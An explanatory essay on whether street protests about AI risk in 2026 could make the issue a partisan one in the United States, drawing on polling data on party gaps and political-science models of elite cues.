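# Would protest about AI risk turn it into a party issue?

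## The argument that protest would turn AI risk into a party issue

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, up to the loss of human control over it or human extinction. In 2026 people who want governments to act on that risk marched in London, San Francisco, Paris and other cities. Others who take the risk just as seriously worry that protest will turn it into a party issue, above all in the United States. They expect protest to make the issue prominent, and prominence to push Republicans and Democrats onto opposite sides, as happened with climate change and some vaccines. Laws and treaties on AI would then depend on which party held power.

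### What the campaigners ask for, and how many they are

Most of the groups want a pause. Pause AI UK, which led hundreds of people to Downing Street on 21 November 2026, calls for a halt to the development of frontier models (the most capable AI systems), the Turkish broadcaster A News reported. Marchers quoted in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak spoke of extinction and loss of control, and one distinguished these dangers from his concerns about cyber security. In the United States the most visible group is Stop the AI Race. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), its organisers want companies to stop building more powerful systems until stronger safeguards and international rules exist, and a global treaty that limits what advanced AI can do. In November the group asked Donald Trump and Xi Jinping for a treaty. La Nación's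 *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* says it would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities. Only governments can grant these demands, so the parties' attitudes matter greatly to both the campaigners and their critics.

Protests about AI risk have been small by the standards of national politics. A News put the London march of February 2026 at more than 300 people. In San Francisco, Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported hundreds of marchers on 11 July, but on 17 September Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen, and Askanews' *Fermate la corsa all'IA, la protesta a San Francisco* about 50. About two dozen also came to OpenAI's office there on 20 October, during a walkout with rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *Freeze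 AI Now* (2026). On 14 November, when gatherings took place in some 20 cities, La Nación reported about 150 people in San Francisco and about 100 in Paris. Crowds of this size cannot show how a mass movement would affect public opinion, so the argument has to rely on the history of other issues and on experiments.

### Prominence and division are different things

The worry involves two quantities that can change independently. *Salience* is how much attention the public pays to an issue and how much the issue affects people's political choices. The *party gap* is the difference between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who give a given answer to a poll question.

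Suppose two pollsters each ask voters, two years in a row, which three issues will decide their vote and whether the government should make companies pause work on the most powerful AI systems. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Both polls, first year | Poll A, second year | Poll B, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents who name AI among their three issues | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Republicans who favour a pause | 62% | 70% | 45% |
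| Democrats who favour a pause | 66% | 74% | 68% |
| Party gap | 4 points | 4 points | 23 points |

In poll A, AI has become an issue that decides votes, and supporters of both parties have moved together. An accident that frightened everybody could cause this. In poll B, hardly anyone gives AI more weight than before, but the gap between the parties has grown from 4 points to 23. A few remarks by a Republican president might be enough to cause this, because many Republicans have no settled view of a pause and recall when polled that their president is against it.

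Such a remark is a *party cue*, a signal about where a party or its leaders stand that people use to form their own opinions. A cue can also cause *out-party backlash*, in which people move away from a position because the other party's leaders or supporters hold it. This would have happened in poll B if Democrats had moved towards a pause because a Republican president disliked it.

Poll B is an example of *partisan sorting*, in which supporters of the two parties move to opposite sides of an issue, so that party predicts opinion. (The sorting has only begun among the invented Republicans, 45% of whom still favour a pause.) *Partisan polarization* is a wide and lasting party gap in which holding the position has become part of belonging to the party. A single year of polling could not establish that. The gap would have to outlast the president who opened it, and Republicans who favoured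 a pause would have to feel that this made them worse Republicans. *Partisan capture* concerns the parties themselves. One party has adopted a cause as its own, and the other opposes it partly for that reason.

Polls may show a party gap on AI even where there is none on AI risk, because pollsters often ask about AI in general, which includes jobs, schools, chatbots and the electricity that data centres use. A Republican and a Democrat may disagree about all of these and still agree about the danger of losing control of the technology.

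### The five premises

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Republicans and Democrats share a concern about AI.
2. They share it because the issue has a low profile.
3. Protest raises the profile.
4. Visible activists give the cause a party colour.
5. Capture by one party would harm the cause.

Polls can test premise 1 directly. A wide party gap on questions about AI risk would count against it, especially if the gap opened before protests became sizable, because protest could not then have ended the agreement between the parties. By 2026 a gap had opened on some questions about AI. Protest might still widen it, but that is a weaker objection than the claim that protest would turn AI risk into a party issue.

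Premise 2 is harder to test because it is about why Republicans and Democrats agree. They may agree because few politicians have told them what to think, in which case publicity puts the agreement at risk. Or they may agree because they have the same reasons to be afraid, in which case publicity might not affect the agreement or might even strengthen it. A poll taken while the issue is obscure would give the same results in either case. Evidence against the premise would have to come from issues that became prominent without dividing the parties, as in poll A, or from issues that divided the parties while most people were paying no attention, as in poll B.

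If news coverage stayed flat after a long series of marches, that would be evidence against premise 3. But a protest that nobody noticed could not divide the parties either, so we can accept the premise for the sake of argument.

Premise 4 concerns the *activist identity*, the political and social type that the public takes a cause's visible campaigners to be. The October walkout illustrates the worry. Its organiser, Irreplaceable, is a nonprofit founded by climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, according to KQED. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the Sunrise Movement (young climate campaigners), Women's March, Blue Future and Schools Drop ICE among its partners, alongside Stop the AI Race. Irreplaceable takes donations through ActBlue, the platform that Democratic campaigns use. It asks for a slowdown that would prevent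 systems posing existential risks, but also for a public say over AI and an economic stake for ordinary Americans. Two months earlier, more than 30 students had protested at OpenAI's Washington lobbying office after a training session by the Sunrise Movement, the Young Democratic Socialists of America and a group called QuitGPT. A student organiser quoted in Common Dreams' *Stop Stealing Our Future* (2026) talked about jobs, drinking water and the buying of elections.

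Some campaigners see the danger of AI safety becoming a party issue. Hunter Glenn, an organiser of the September march in San Francisco, argued that people should treat it as bipartisan, Africanews reported. The reception on the right was not encouraging. Eastman (2026) put the word "protests" in quotation marks in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, an article on the conservative site Legal Insurrection. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 forum post, claims that AI safety is already "starting to be seen as kind of left-coded".

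None of this establishes premise 4. A list of partner organisations identifies the campaigners, but the premise is about how the rest of the public sees them, and a hostile columnist may have been hostile anyway. The best test would be an experiment that showed some Republicans a report of a protest and others a report of the same demand without the protesters. If both groups supported the demand equally, and were equally likely to call it a Democratic cause, there would be good reason to doubt premise 4.

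Premise 5 has some force because the campaigners are asking for a formal treaty, which needs the votes of two thirds of the United States Senate, and neither party has that many seats. Any cause that one party captured and then advanced by passing laws when it had the majority would count against the premise. A cause captured by one party may do worse than one both parties warmly support but still better than one both ignore. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, has argued against building a popular movement at all. Even a reader who accepts all five premises would reach that conclusion only by also assuming that the harm from party division outweighs whatever protest gains.

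The premises also offer two separate routes to the conclusion. First, prominence might draw the parties in regardless of who the campaigners are, since politicians have reason to fight over an issue that voters care about. Second, even if prominent issues do not usually divide the parties, the campaigners might look like supporters of one party and put off supporters of the other. Disproving premise 2 therefore rules out only the first route, and disproving premise 4 rules out only the second.

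### How the worry took shape

The worry that AI risk would become a party issue predates the marches and at first had little to do with them. In early 2020 Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who had campaigned on the effects of automation, dropped out of the race for the Democratic presidential nomination. A commenter in an online discussion of AI risk suggested that this might be just as well. The parties tend to take opposite stances, the commenter reasoned, so a Democratic nominee who talked about AI might have led Trump to take the contrary view and his voters to follow. Another participant argued that parties are coalitions, so when a cause gains power by joining one, its opponents have reason to join the other. The first commenter also thought AI differed from climate change, because oil companies had fought the activists, whereas AI companies had accepted much of the concern, at least in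 public.

For years people working on AI risk mostly kept away from the public, which Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes as a deliberate choice. They talked to researchers, executives and policymakers, and saw little reason to explain themselves to anyone else. When a popular movement began to look possible, some were uneasy. One commenter under the forum post *The Dial of Progress* thought mass movements were hard to aim at precise solutions and feared that polarization would make sane discussion harder. The same commenter conceded that a movement to shut down AI might arise anyway, and might be worse if the specialists stayed out of it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) pointed to climate change and the Covid pandemic as warnings of what politicization can do. Their subject was the quarrel between researchers on "AI ethics", who deal with harms such as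 biased algorithms, and those on "AI safety", not trouble caused by street protest.

Nobody could be sure which party would end up on which side. A forum user, Odd anon, expected the right to become more safety-minded than the left, and cited two polls. In an Ipsos survey, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters agreed that AI might put the future of humankind at risk. In the other poll, 31% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats were "very worried" that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. By 2024, *Twitter thread on politics of AI safety* described the parties as drifting apart on whether to prefer safety or speed. A 2025 post, *AI politics polarization and chaos*, assumed that the left would favour regulation and the right would resist it. It drew the opposite conclusion from most writers, suggesting that safety advocates might do well to join liberal activist groups early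 and shape their protests.

The fullest early statement of the worry came in another forum post of 2025, written for effective altruists (people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good). Its author argued that American issues become politicized almost by default, that AI safety had so far avoided this, and that in the worst case opposition to safety measures would become part of one party's ideology. The author borrowed a distinction from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. In a closed policy subsystem, a small set of agencies, committees and interest groups handles an issue in technical terms, and policy changes gradually. In the open political arena, the parties fight over the issue, and policy can change abruptly. On the author's account, gun control moved from a closed subsystem to the open arena after activists at the National Rifle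 Association's 1977 convention shifted the organisation's focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending gun rights.

According to the post, a social movement can carry an issue from the closed setting into the open one, but so can a dramatic event or a new moral story in the media. The author thought that association with AI ethics, which already looked left-wing, was one of the most likely ways for AI safety to become divisive, and advised safety advocates to appear neither allied with that field nor opposed to it. The author also softened the prediction in light of the gun case. Supporters of both parties still back some gun restrictions, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders, and the author thought a divided public would probably still agree on some AI safety measures. Another forum user argued that any issue prominent enough in American politics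 becomes partisan whatever its advocates do, and concluded that advocates should try to delay AI becoming prominent and get bills through Congress quietly in the meantime.

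## How far Republicans and Democrats still agree about AI

Premise 1, that Republicans and Democrats share a concern about AI, was almost literally true in June 2025. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 adults that month and found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life (*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). A year later, Pew found that Democrats were clearly more worried than Republicans, and other 2026 polls found much wider partisan gaps on what the government should do about AI.

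### Concern about AI has changed sides

Pew has asked this question since 2021. Respondents can say they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. For each year, the table gives the share of each party that was more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026) and the gap between them. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters.

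| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans 14 points higher |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans 14 points higher |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans 13 points higher |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans 9 points higher |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats 1 point higher |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats 7 points higher |

Republicans were the more concerned party at first, but their lead shrank and disappeared, and then Democrats took the lead. The 7-point gap in 2026 is half the size of the gap in 2021, so a person's party was a better guide to their concern about AI five years ago than it is now. Read without the earlier rows, the last two could suggest that the gap will keep widening, because they show it opening from almost nothing.

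Since 2023, concern about AI has changed mostly at the ideological ends of the two parties. It rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew found no significant change among moderate and conservative Democrats, or among moderate and liberal Republicans. In 2023 liberal Democrats were no more concerned than their party as a whole, but by 2026 they were 7 points above it. This looks like an early stage of partisan sorting, in which the most committed people on each side move first. A gap that follows ideology may also be harder to close, which is a reason to take the 7 points more seriously than their size suggests.

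In 2026, only 10% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats were more excited than concerned about AI. As concern fell among Republicans after 2023, the share of Republicans who were equally concerned and excited rose from 31% to 40%. Most of the disagreement is between people who are worried and people who have mixed feelings.

The gap between the parties on jobs has reversed too, though here only Democrats' views changed much. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats said so.

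In 2023, Republicans led Democrats in concern about AI by 13 points. By June 2025 Democrats led by 1, a shift of 14 points, and their lead grew by another 6 over the following year. Most of the change therefore came before the marches of 2026 and cannot be explained by them.

### The parties mostly agree about the danger

Pew asked about AI in general, and pollsters have asked about AI risk itself less often. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. In the earlier Ipsos survey that the forum user Odd anon cited, Trump voters were the more worried side, by 10 points. This change is in the same direction as Pew's, but it may be smaller than it looks, because Ipsos asked only whether AI might put humankind at risk,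 and a candidate's voters are not quite the same group as a party's supporters.

A survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 found almost no gap between Democrats and Republicans on how risky AI would be for society. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the top two of five risk categories. Respondents had first read a description of AI that mentioned self-driving cars, photo applications and entertainment recommendations as well as military uses, so many may not have been thinking of catastrophe.

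The most recent evidence on loss of control is a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published in autumn 2026. About 8 in 10 adults, including most supporters of both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. This is a weak test of opinion because hardly anyone would say that human control is unimportant, and respondents did not have to give anything up for it.

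Republicans and Democrats also agree on questions that set safety against another goal, which are more informative. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether regulation should give priority to protecting the public or to promoting innovation, and 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose protecting the public. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a similar result from an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September 2026, when Trump was publicly attacking people who warned about AI. In that poll, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Fox News had earlier asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025) reports that 8 in 10 preferred careful development, with majorities in every group.

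Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they are concerned about AI than in whether they are concerned. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone in March 2026 for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among Democrats, 89% were at least somewhat concerned about AI, compared with 78% of Republicans, a gap of 11 points. The gap was 21 points for those who were *very* concerned, at 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans. AI will therefore look like a more Democratic issue to a politician who counts only the voters who might act on their concern than to one who counts everyone who is concerned.

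Two polls taken a few months apart found quite different gaps between the parties on whether AI is developing too fast. YouGov (2026) found at the end of May that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the later AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer, perhaps because of the president's opposition to slowing down. But the pollsters recruit respondents differently and used different wording, and two polls are too few to establish a trend. Until the same pollster repeats the question, it is safer to conclude only that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think AI is moving too fast, and that the size of the gap is uncertain.

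### The parties divide over the government's part

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults from 17 February to 20 March 2026 and 1,320 from 16 June to 19 July, of whom 1,241 had also answered in the first wave. It asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans answered "too little" in the first wave, and 80% and 58% in the second. The gap between the parties was 24 points in the first wave and 22 in the second, a difference well within the sampling error.

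In the same summer wave, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. That 5-point gap is too small for pessimism about AI to explain most of the gap on regulation. Republicans who disagreed with the Democratic majority on regulation mostly thought the current amount was about right. That was the view of 31% of Republicans, while 9% thought there was too much regulation, compared with 8% of Democrats.

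Among Annenberg's respondents, the party gap in expectations about AI depends heavily on the area of life. In the summer, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, a gap of 21 points on a subject that divided the parties long before AI did. The gap was 16 points on jobs but 9 on both privacy and children's safety online. In the spring, 57% of each party expected AI to benefit medical research.

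Support for regulation in principle falls somewhere between the two. Eichen and colleagues found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict government regulation of AI. They described the parties as being "of one mind", partly because party had no significant effect after they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. But because most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, holding ideology constant removes much of what people ordinarily mean by a party gap. The 12-point gap remains when the two parties' supporters answer a poll or vote. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found the same gap on a more specific proposal. According to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before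 wide release.

Republicans and Democrats disagreed about whether to trust the government to regulate AI even when they were equally concerned about it. In March 2025 Pew Research Center asked 3,605 adults whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. It found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States, while a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union. Trump had been back in office for two months, and Republicans may simply have trusted the government more because their own party ran it.

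Democrats and Republicans split over AI regulation when asked to compare Trump with Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024. In its spring wave, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump had at regulating AI. Among Democrats, 73% said better, and among Republicans, 68% said worse. No comparison group answered the question without the two names, so the survey cannot measure how naming them affected the answers. The split was wider on immigration, where 85% of Democrats said better and 85% of Republicans said worse. Of the eight subjects in the survey, AI had the highest share of people answering "about the same", at 24%.

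Many Republicans have not made up their minds about the president's record on AI. *Trump and AI* found that 77% of Republicans approved of the way he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were not sure. Democrats were more certain, and 86% disapproved. A party cue could most easily move the undecided Republicans.

Republicans and Democrats disagree about international coordination, which matters most to campaigners who want a treaty. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, voters from both parties agreed about protecting the public, but 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the United States to act independently.

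The table puts the questions in order, from the narrowest gap to the widest. Democrats gave the answer more often in every case.

| Answer | Source and date of poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
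| AI's effect on the country will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Protecting the public comes before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| Safety comes before innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 56% | 49% | 7 |
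| The government should regulate AI strictly | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| The United States should coordinate with other countries | Fox News, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
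| AI is developing too fast | Los Angeles Times (AP-NORC), autumn 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | over 20 |

### Voters trust neither party much on AI

If AI had become one party's issue, voters would probably know which party it was, but in 2026 they disagreed. In April, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in September put the Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%. Both results were within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a "significant advantage". At the end of the month, a polling analyst in Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) listed AI among the issues on which independents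 were siding with Democrats.

In the Times/Siena poll, Republicans led on AI by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30. Overall, AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led, and voters preferred Democrats even on immigration and the economy. This suggests that the public did not already see AI as a Democratic cause.

Some of the apparent party loyalty comes from how the question was asked. In the Fox News poll, nearly everyone picked a party, and 84% of Republicans picked their own. The AP-NORC poll let people say they trusted both parties equally or neither, and about 4 in 10 adults chose neither while nearly 2 in 10 chose both. Among each party's supporters, only about half thought their own party was better equipped, and roughly 3 in 10 said neither was. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an earlier NBC News poll of 1,000 registered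 voters, taken in late February and early March, also found that voters trusted neither party to handle the problems AI would bring.

### AI and the vote in November 2026

Public attention to AI hardly changed in the first half of 2026. In Annenberg's spring wave, 78% of adults had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI. In the summer wave 76% had, including 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans. But people can hear a lot about AI without it affecting their vote. Quinnipiac University found in September that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI, but that figure also doesn't show how many would have voted against a candidate over the issue.

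Exit polls from the midterm elections on 3 November asked about data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, rather than AI itself. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority of voters had called them a top issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that they were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important one, and that most Republicans and most Democrats did not want a data centre in their community.

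CNN's exit poll asked voters for their single top concern, which forced them to rank issues; a question about major factors would have let them choose as many as they liked. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reported the early results: 39% of voters named the economy, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. Those shares add up to 100%, so either AI was not on the list or almost nobody chose it. If it was not on the list, the poll does not show how many voters would have put it first.

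A vote against a data centre may have little to do with AI risk. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which people explained their opposition in their own words. Environmental harm came up in 28% of the answers, and a broad distrust of AI and its industry in 13%. By November, data centres had become a prominent enough issue to matter in an election, but the polls do not show that fear of losing control of AI had.

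### Premise 1 as it stands

Republicans and Democrats still agree about the danger of AI, but not about much of the policy. Large majorities of both parties' supporters still put safety before innovation, and protest could damage that agreement. The public was not united behind government action on AI in 2026, so a protest movement would not be what divided it.

The evidence that the parties agree about the threat to humanity, the most important question, is also dated. The UMass Amherst figures come from April 2025, before Democrats overtook Republicans in Pew's series, and the same question might produce a wider gap today. More recent evidence shows disagreement over a treaty, the campaigners' main demand. Most Republican voters would rather the United States acted alone, and a treaty would need the support of Republican senators.

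## Whether a low profile protects an issue from party division

Premise 2 is that Republicans and Democrats share a concern about AI because the issue has a low profile. AI itself gets a lot of attention. In June, the consultancy Narrative Strategies (2026) asked 1,033 registered voters how much they had recently seen, read or heard about it, and 48% said "a lot", compared with 36% for health care costs. People know much less about where politicians stand. Many Republicans were unsure what they thought of Trump's AI policy. Many people also saw no difference between Trump and Harris on AI regulation, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center suggested this was because party lines on it were not yet established.

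So the premise is more plausible as a claim about party cues than about AI as a topic.

### How a message changes an opinion

The standard account of how leaders influence the public is the Receive-Accept-Sample model, which the political scientist John Zaller set out in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a teaching summary, lists its axioms.

1. **Reception.** The more closely people follow an issue, the more likely they are to come across political messages about it and understand them.
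2. **Resistance.** People resist arguments that conflict with their political predispositions, such as their values or party loyalty. But they can do so only if they know enough to notice the conflict.
3. **Accessibility.** The more recently people have thought about a consideration, the more easily it comes to mind.
4. **Response.** People answer a poll question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.

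The second axiom explains why it matters who sends a message. Suppose a Republican hears an argument for an AI treaty and doesn't know who supports the treaty. He may accept the argument, because nothing in it obviously conflicts with being a Republican. If he learns that Democratic leaders support the treaty, he has a reason to resist the argument.

A one-sided campaign may have most effect on people who follow politics moderately, because they hear the message but do not recognise where it comes from. People who follow politics closely receive most messages but are good at rejecting those from the other side, while people who ignore politics would accept almost anything but hear little.

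### When leaders agree and when they disagree

Zaller distinguished two patterns of opinion. One, which he called the mainstream effect, occurs when political leaders agree on a policy. Nobody then has a party reason to resist it, and support is highest among the people who follow politics most closely, whichever party they belong to. *The mainstream and polarization effects*, a chapter of his book, opens with an example, Richard Nixon's announcement of wage and price controls in the late summer of 1971. Commentators across the political spectrum immediately welcomed the controls, even though they were a major departure from the administration's policy.

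When leaders disagree, attentive people hear both sides and accept their own side's message, so the party gap is wider among people who pay more attention. Zaller called this the polarization effect, and his best-known example is the Vietnam War. Early in the war, when leaders of both parties backed it, support rose with political awareness among both liberals and conservatives. By 1970 many liberal leaders had turned against the war, and so had politically aware liberals, while politically aware conservatives mostly still supported it.

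Opinion on AI shows some signs of the second pattern. The change in opinion that Pew Research Center has found since 2023 came mainly from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, who tend to follow politics more closely than moderates. But Pew divided people by ideology, and liberals may have grown more worried for reasons unrelated to party leaders. A better test would compare the party gap among people who have heard a lot about AI policy with the gap among people who have heard little.

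Zaller later wrote in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that he still considered the model sound, but that he had understated the force of opinions that leaders cannot easily shape. Fear of losing control of AI may be one of these. Most Republicans still put safety ahead of innovation in September, despite Trump's attacks on people who warned about AI.

### A worked example

The model makes it possible to work out what prominence does to the party gap. The figures here are invented. Suppose somebody proposes an AI treaty on which nobody yet has an opinion, and political leaders begin to argue for it. People come to support the treaty only if they receive the message and accept it. If the message reaches the same share of each party, then:

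party gap = share who receive the message × (acceptance among Democrats − acceptance among Republicans)

| Share who receive the message | Acceptance among Democrats | Acceptance among Republicans | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 8% | 32 points |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
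| 80% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

Publicity widens a division that party cues have created, but it does not create one. In the first two rows, only Democratic leaders support the treaty, so Republicans mostly resist it, and publicity makes the gap between the parties four times as wide. In the last two rows, leaders of both parties support the treaty, and publicity persuades another 30% of each party without opening a gap.

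The arithmetic leaves out, among other things, the possibility that messages reach one party's supporters more than the other's. In Annenberg's summer survey, 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. If those were the shares who received the message, and half of the recipients in each party accepted it, 40.5% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans would support the treaty, a gap of 4.5 points even though both groups accepted the message at the same rate.

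The strongest argument for premise 2 is that acceptance can also change as an issue becomes prominent. While few people are paying attention, Republicans may not know that the treaty is a Democratic proposal, and half of those who hear about it may accept it. If they learn who is behind it through publicity, their acceptance might fall to 10% just as reception rises to 80%. The gap would then go from 0 to 32 points. Polls would show agreement collapsing as soon as the issue became prominent, even though the leaders had disagreed from the start.

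Acceptance might instead become more equal between the parties, because people who know more about a policy may depend less on their party. But party cues would have to matter much less on prominent issues to keep the gap from growing. For the gap to stay at 8 points while reception rises from 20% to 80%, the difference in acceptance would have to fall from 40 points to 10. If it only halved, the gap would double to 16 points.

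### The nanotechnology experiment

People can also divide over a technology without hearing from any politician. In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, and colleagues showed this for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre. Polls had found that few Americans claimed to know much about the subject, but those who did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some researchers had concluded that support would grow as people learned more.

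Kahan's team tested this on about 1,850 Americans, some of whom read balanced information about the risks and benefits of nanotechnology. Among those who did not read it, people with different cultural values had similar views. Opinion divided along cultural lines among those who did. Readers with egalitarian or communitarian values, who tend to blame commerce and industry for inequality and environmental harm, tended to think the risks outweighed the benefits, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008). Readers with pro-commerce values moved toward the opposite view.

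The team also had an explanation for the earlier polls. People who like commerce and technology tend to read about new technologies before others do, so those who knew about nanotechnology were already inclined to favour it, rather than being persuaded by what they learned.

Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) reported that about 80% of the participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology before the study, but 90% already had a view on whether its risks outweighed its benefits when it began. Their views agreed in a poll, but no longer did after they read a short text.

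This is better evidence for premise 2 than Zaller's model, because nobody told the participants what Democrats or Republicans thought. In the terms of the worked example, acceptance differed because of what the message was about. But the experiment concerned cultural values, not party. Egalitarians are more often Democrats and admirers of free enterprise are more often Republicans, so a cultural division could become a party gap. The match is loose, though, because many Republicans distrust big business, and technology companies in particular.

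The participants also read about nanotechnology by themselves, without friends, newscasters or politicians to tell them which side their own group was on. Such cues may matter more than the information does, and Kahan later tested their effect in an experiment on the Zika virus.

AI could divide people by values in the same way, but at the end of 2025 opinion about AI did not follow the usual divide over regulation. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters for the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, asked whether people worried more about too little or too much government regulation, first of AI and then of business in general.

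| More worried that the government will not regulate enough | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 71% | 62% | 9 points |
| Business in general | 65% | 25% | 40 points |

Most of these Republicans did not see AI as a business regulation issue. If someone persuaded them to, Zaller's second axiom suggests they would have a new reason to resist. In 2026 Annenberg found a party gap of over 20 points on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The questions differ, so it is unclear whether some Republicans have since made the connection.

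### Whether cues matter less on prominent issues

In an experiment by David Ciuk and Berwood Yost (2016), party cues had less influence on opinion about a more prominent policy issue than about a less prominent one, and the content of the policy had more. This fits the idea that people use a party label as a shortcut when they know little else about an issue.

Other experiments support the part of this explanation about information. Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, gave people both party cues and descriptions of a policy, and found that the descriptions generally affected them at least as much as the cues. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments to separate the effects of knowing more and thinking harder. Information about a policy weakened the influence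 of party cues, but thinking harder by itself did not.

Publicity would not necessarily protect AI risk from party division, because an issue can become very prominent without most people learning what the proposals are. A news report on a Senate hearing might explain what a licensing rule for AI models would require. A report on a protest might consist of a slogan, a crowd estimate and a comment from a senator on each side, which would give viewers more cues than information.

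*Do voters follow* tracked opinion in Norway as an issue became prominent. In 2014 the government proposed a ban on street begging, and the study surveyed the same people in four waves before, during and after the controversy. Party cues had modest effects as the proposal gained attention. When a party changed its position, its voters did not automatically follow, and opinion among the different parties' voters moved in the same direction. Premise 2 rules out this pattern when leaders disagree publicly about a widely discussed subject, as they did here. But Norway has several parties that form coalitions, and its voters have less reason than Americans to treat a policy as belonging to one of two camps.

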